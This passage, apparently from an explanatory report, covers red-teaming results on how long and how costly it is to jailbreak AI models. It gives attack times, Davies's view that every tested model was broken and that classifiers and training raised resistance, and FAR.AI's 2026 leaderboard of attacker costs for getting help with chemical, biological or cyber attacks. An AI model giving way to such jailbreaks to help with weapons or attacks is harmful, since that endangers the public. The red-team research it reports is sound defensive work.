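| Same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Current models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

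Davies calls time a rough measure. The ten-minute result for the older model came from a public attack the team already knew, so the factor of 40 depends partly on which attacks were already available. The team still broke every model it tested. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. That would also explain why the same model is harder to break on some subjects than on others, since companies concentrate their defences on the few subjects they consider most dangerous.

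The differences between providers persisted in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. Its attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than \$300 each, but failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A longer or better-adapted search might still break those two models. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, using only defences that at least one developer already has in production.
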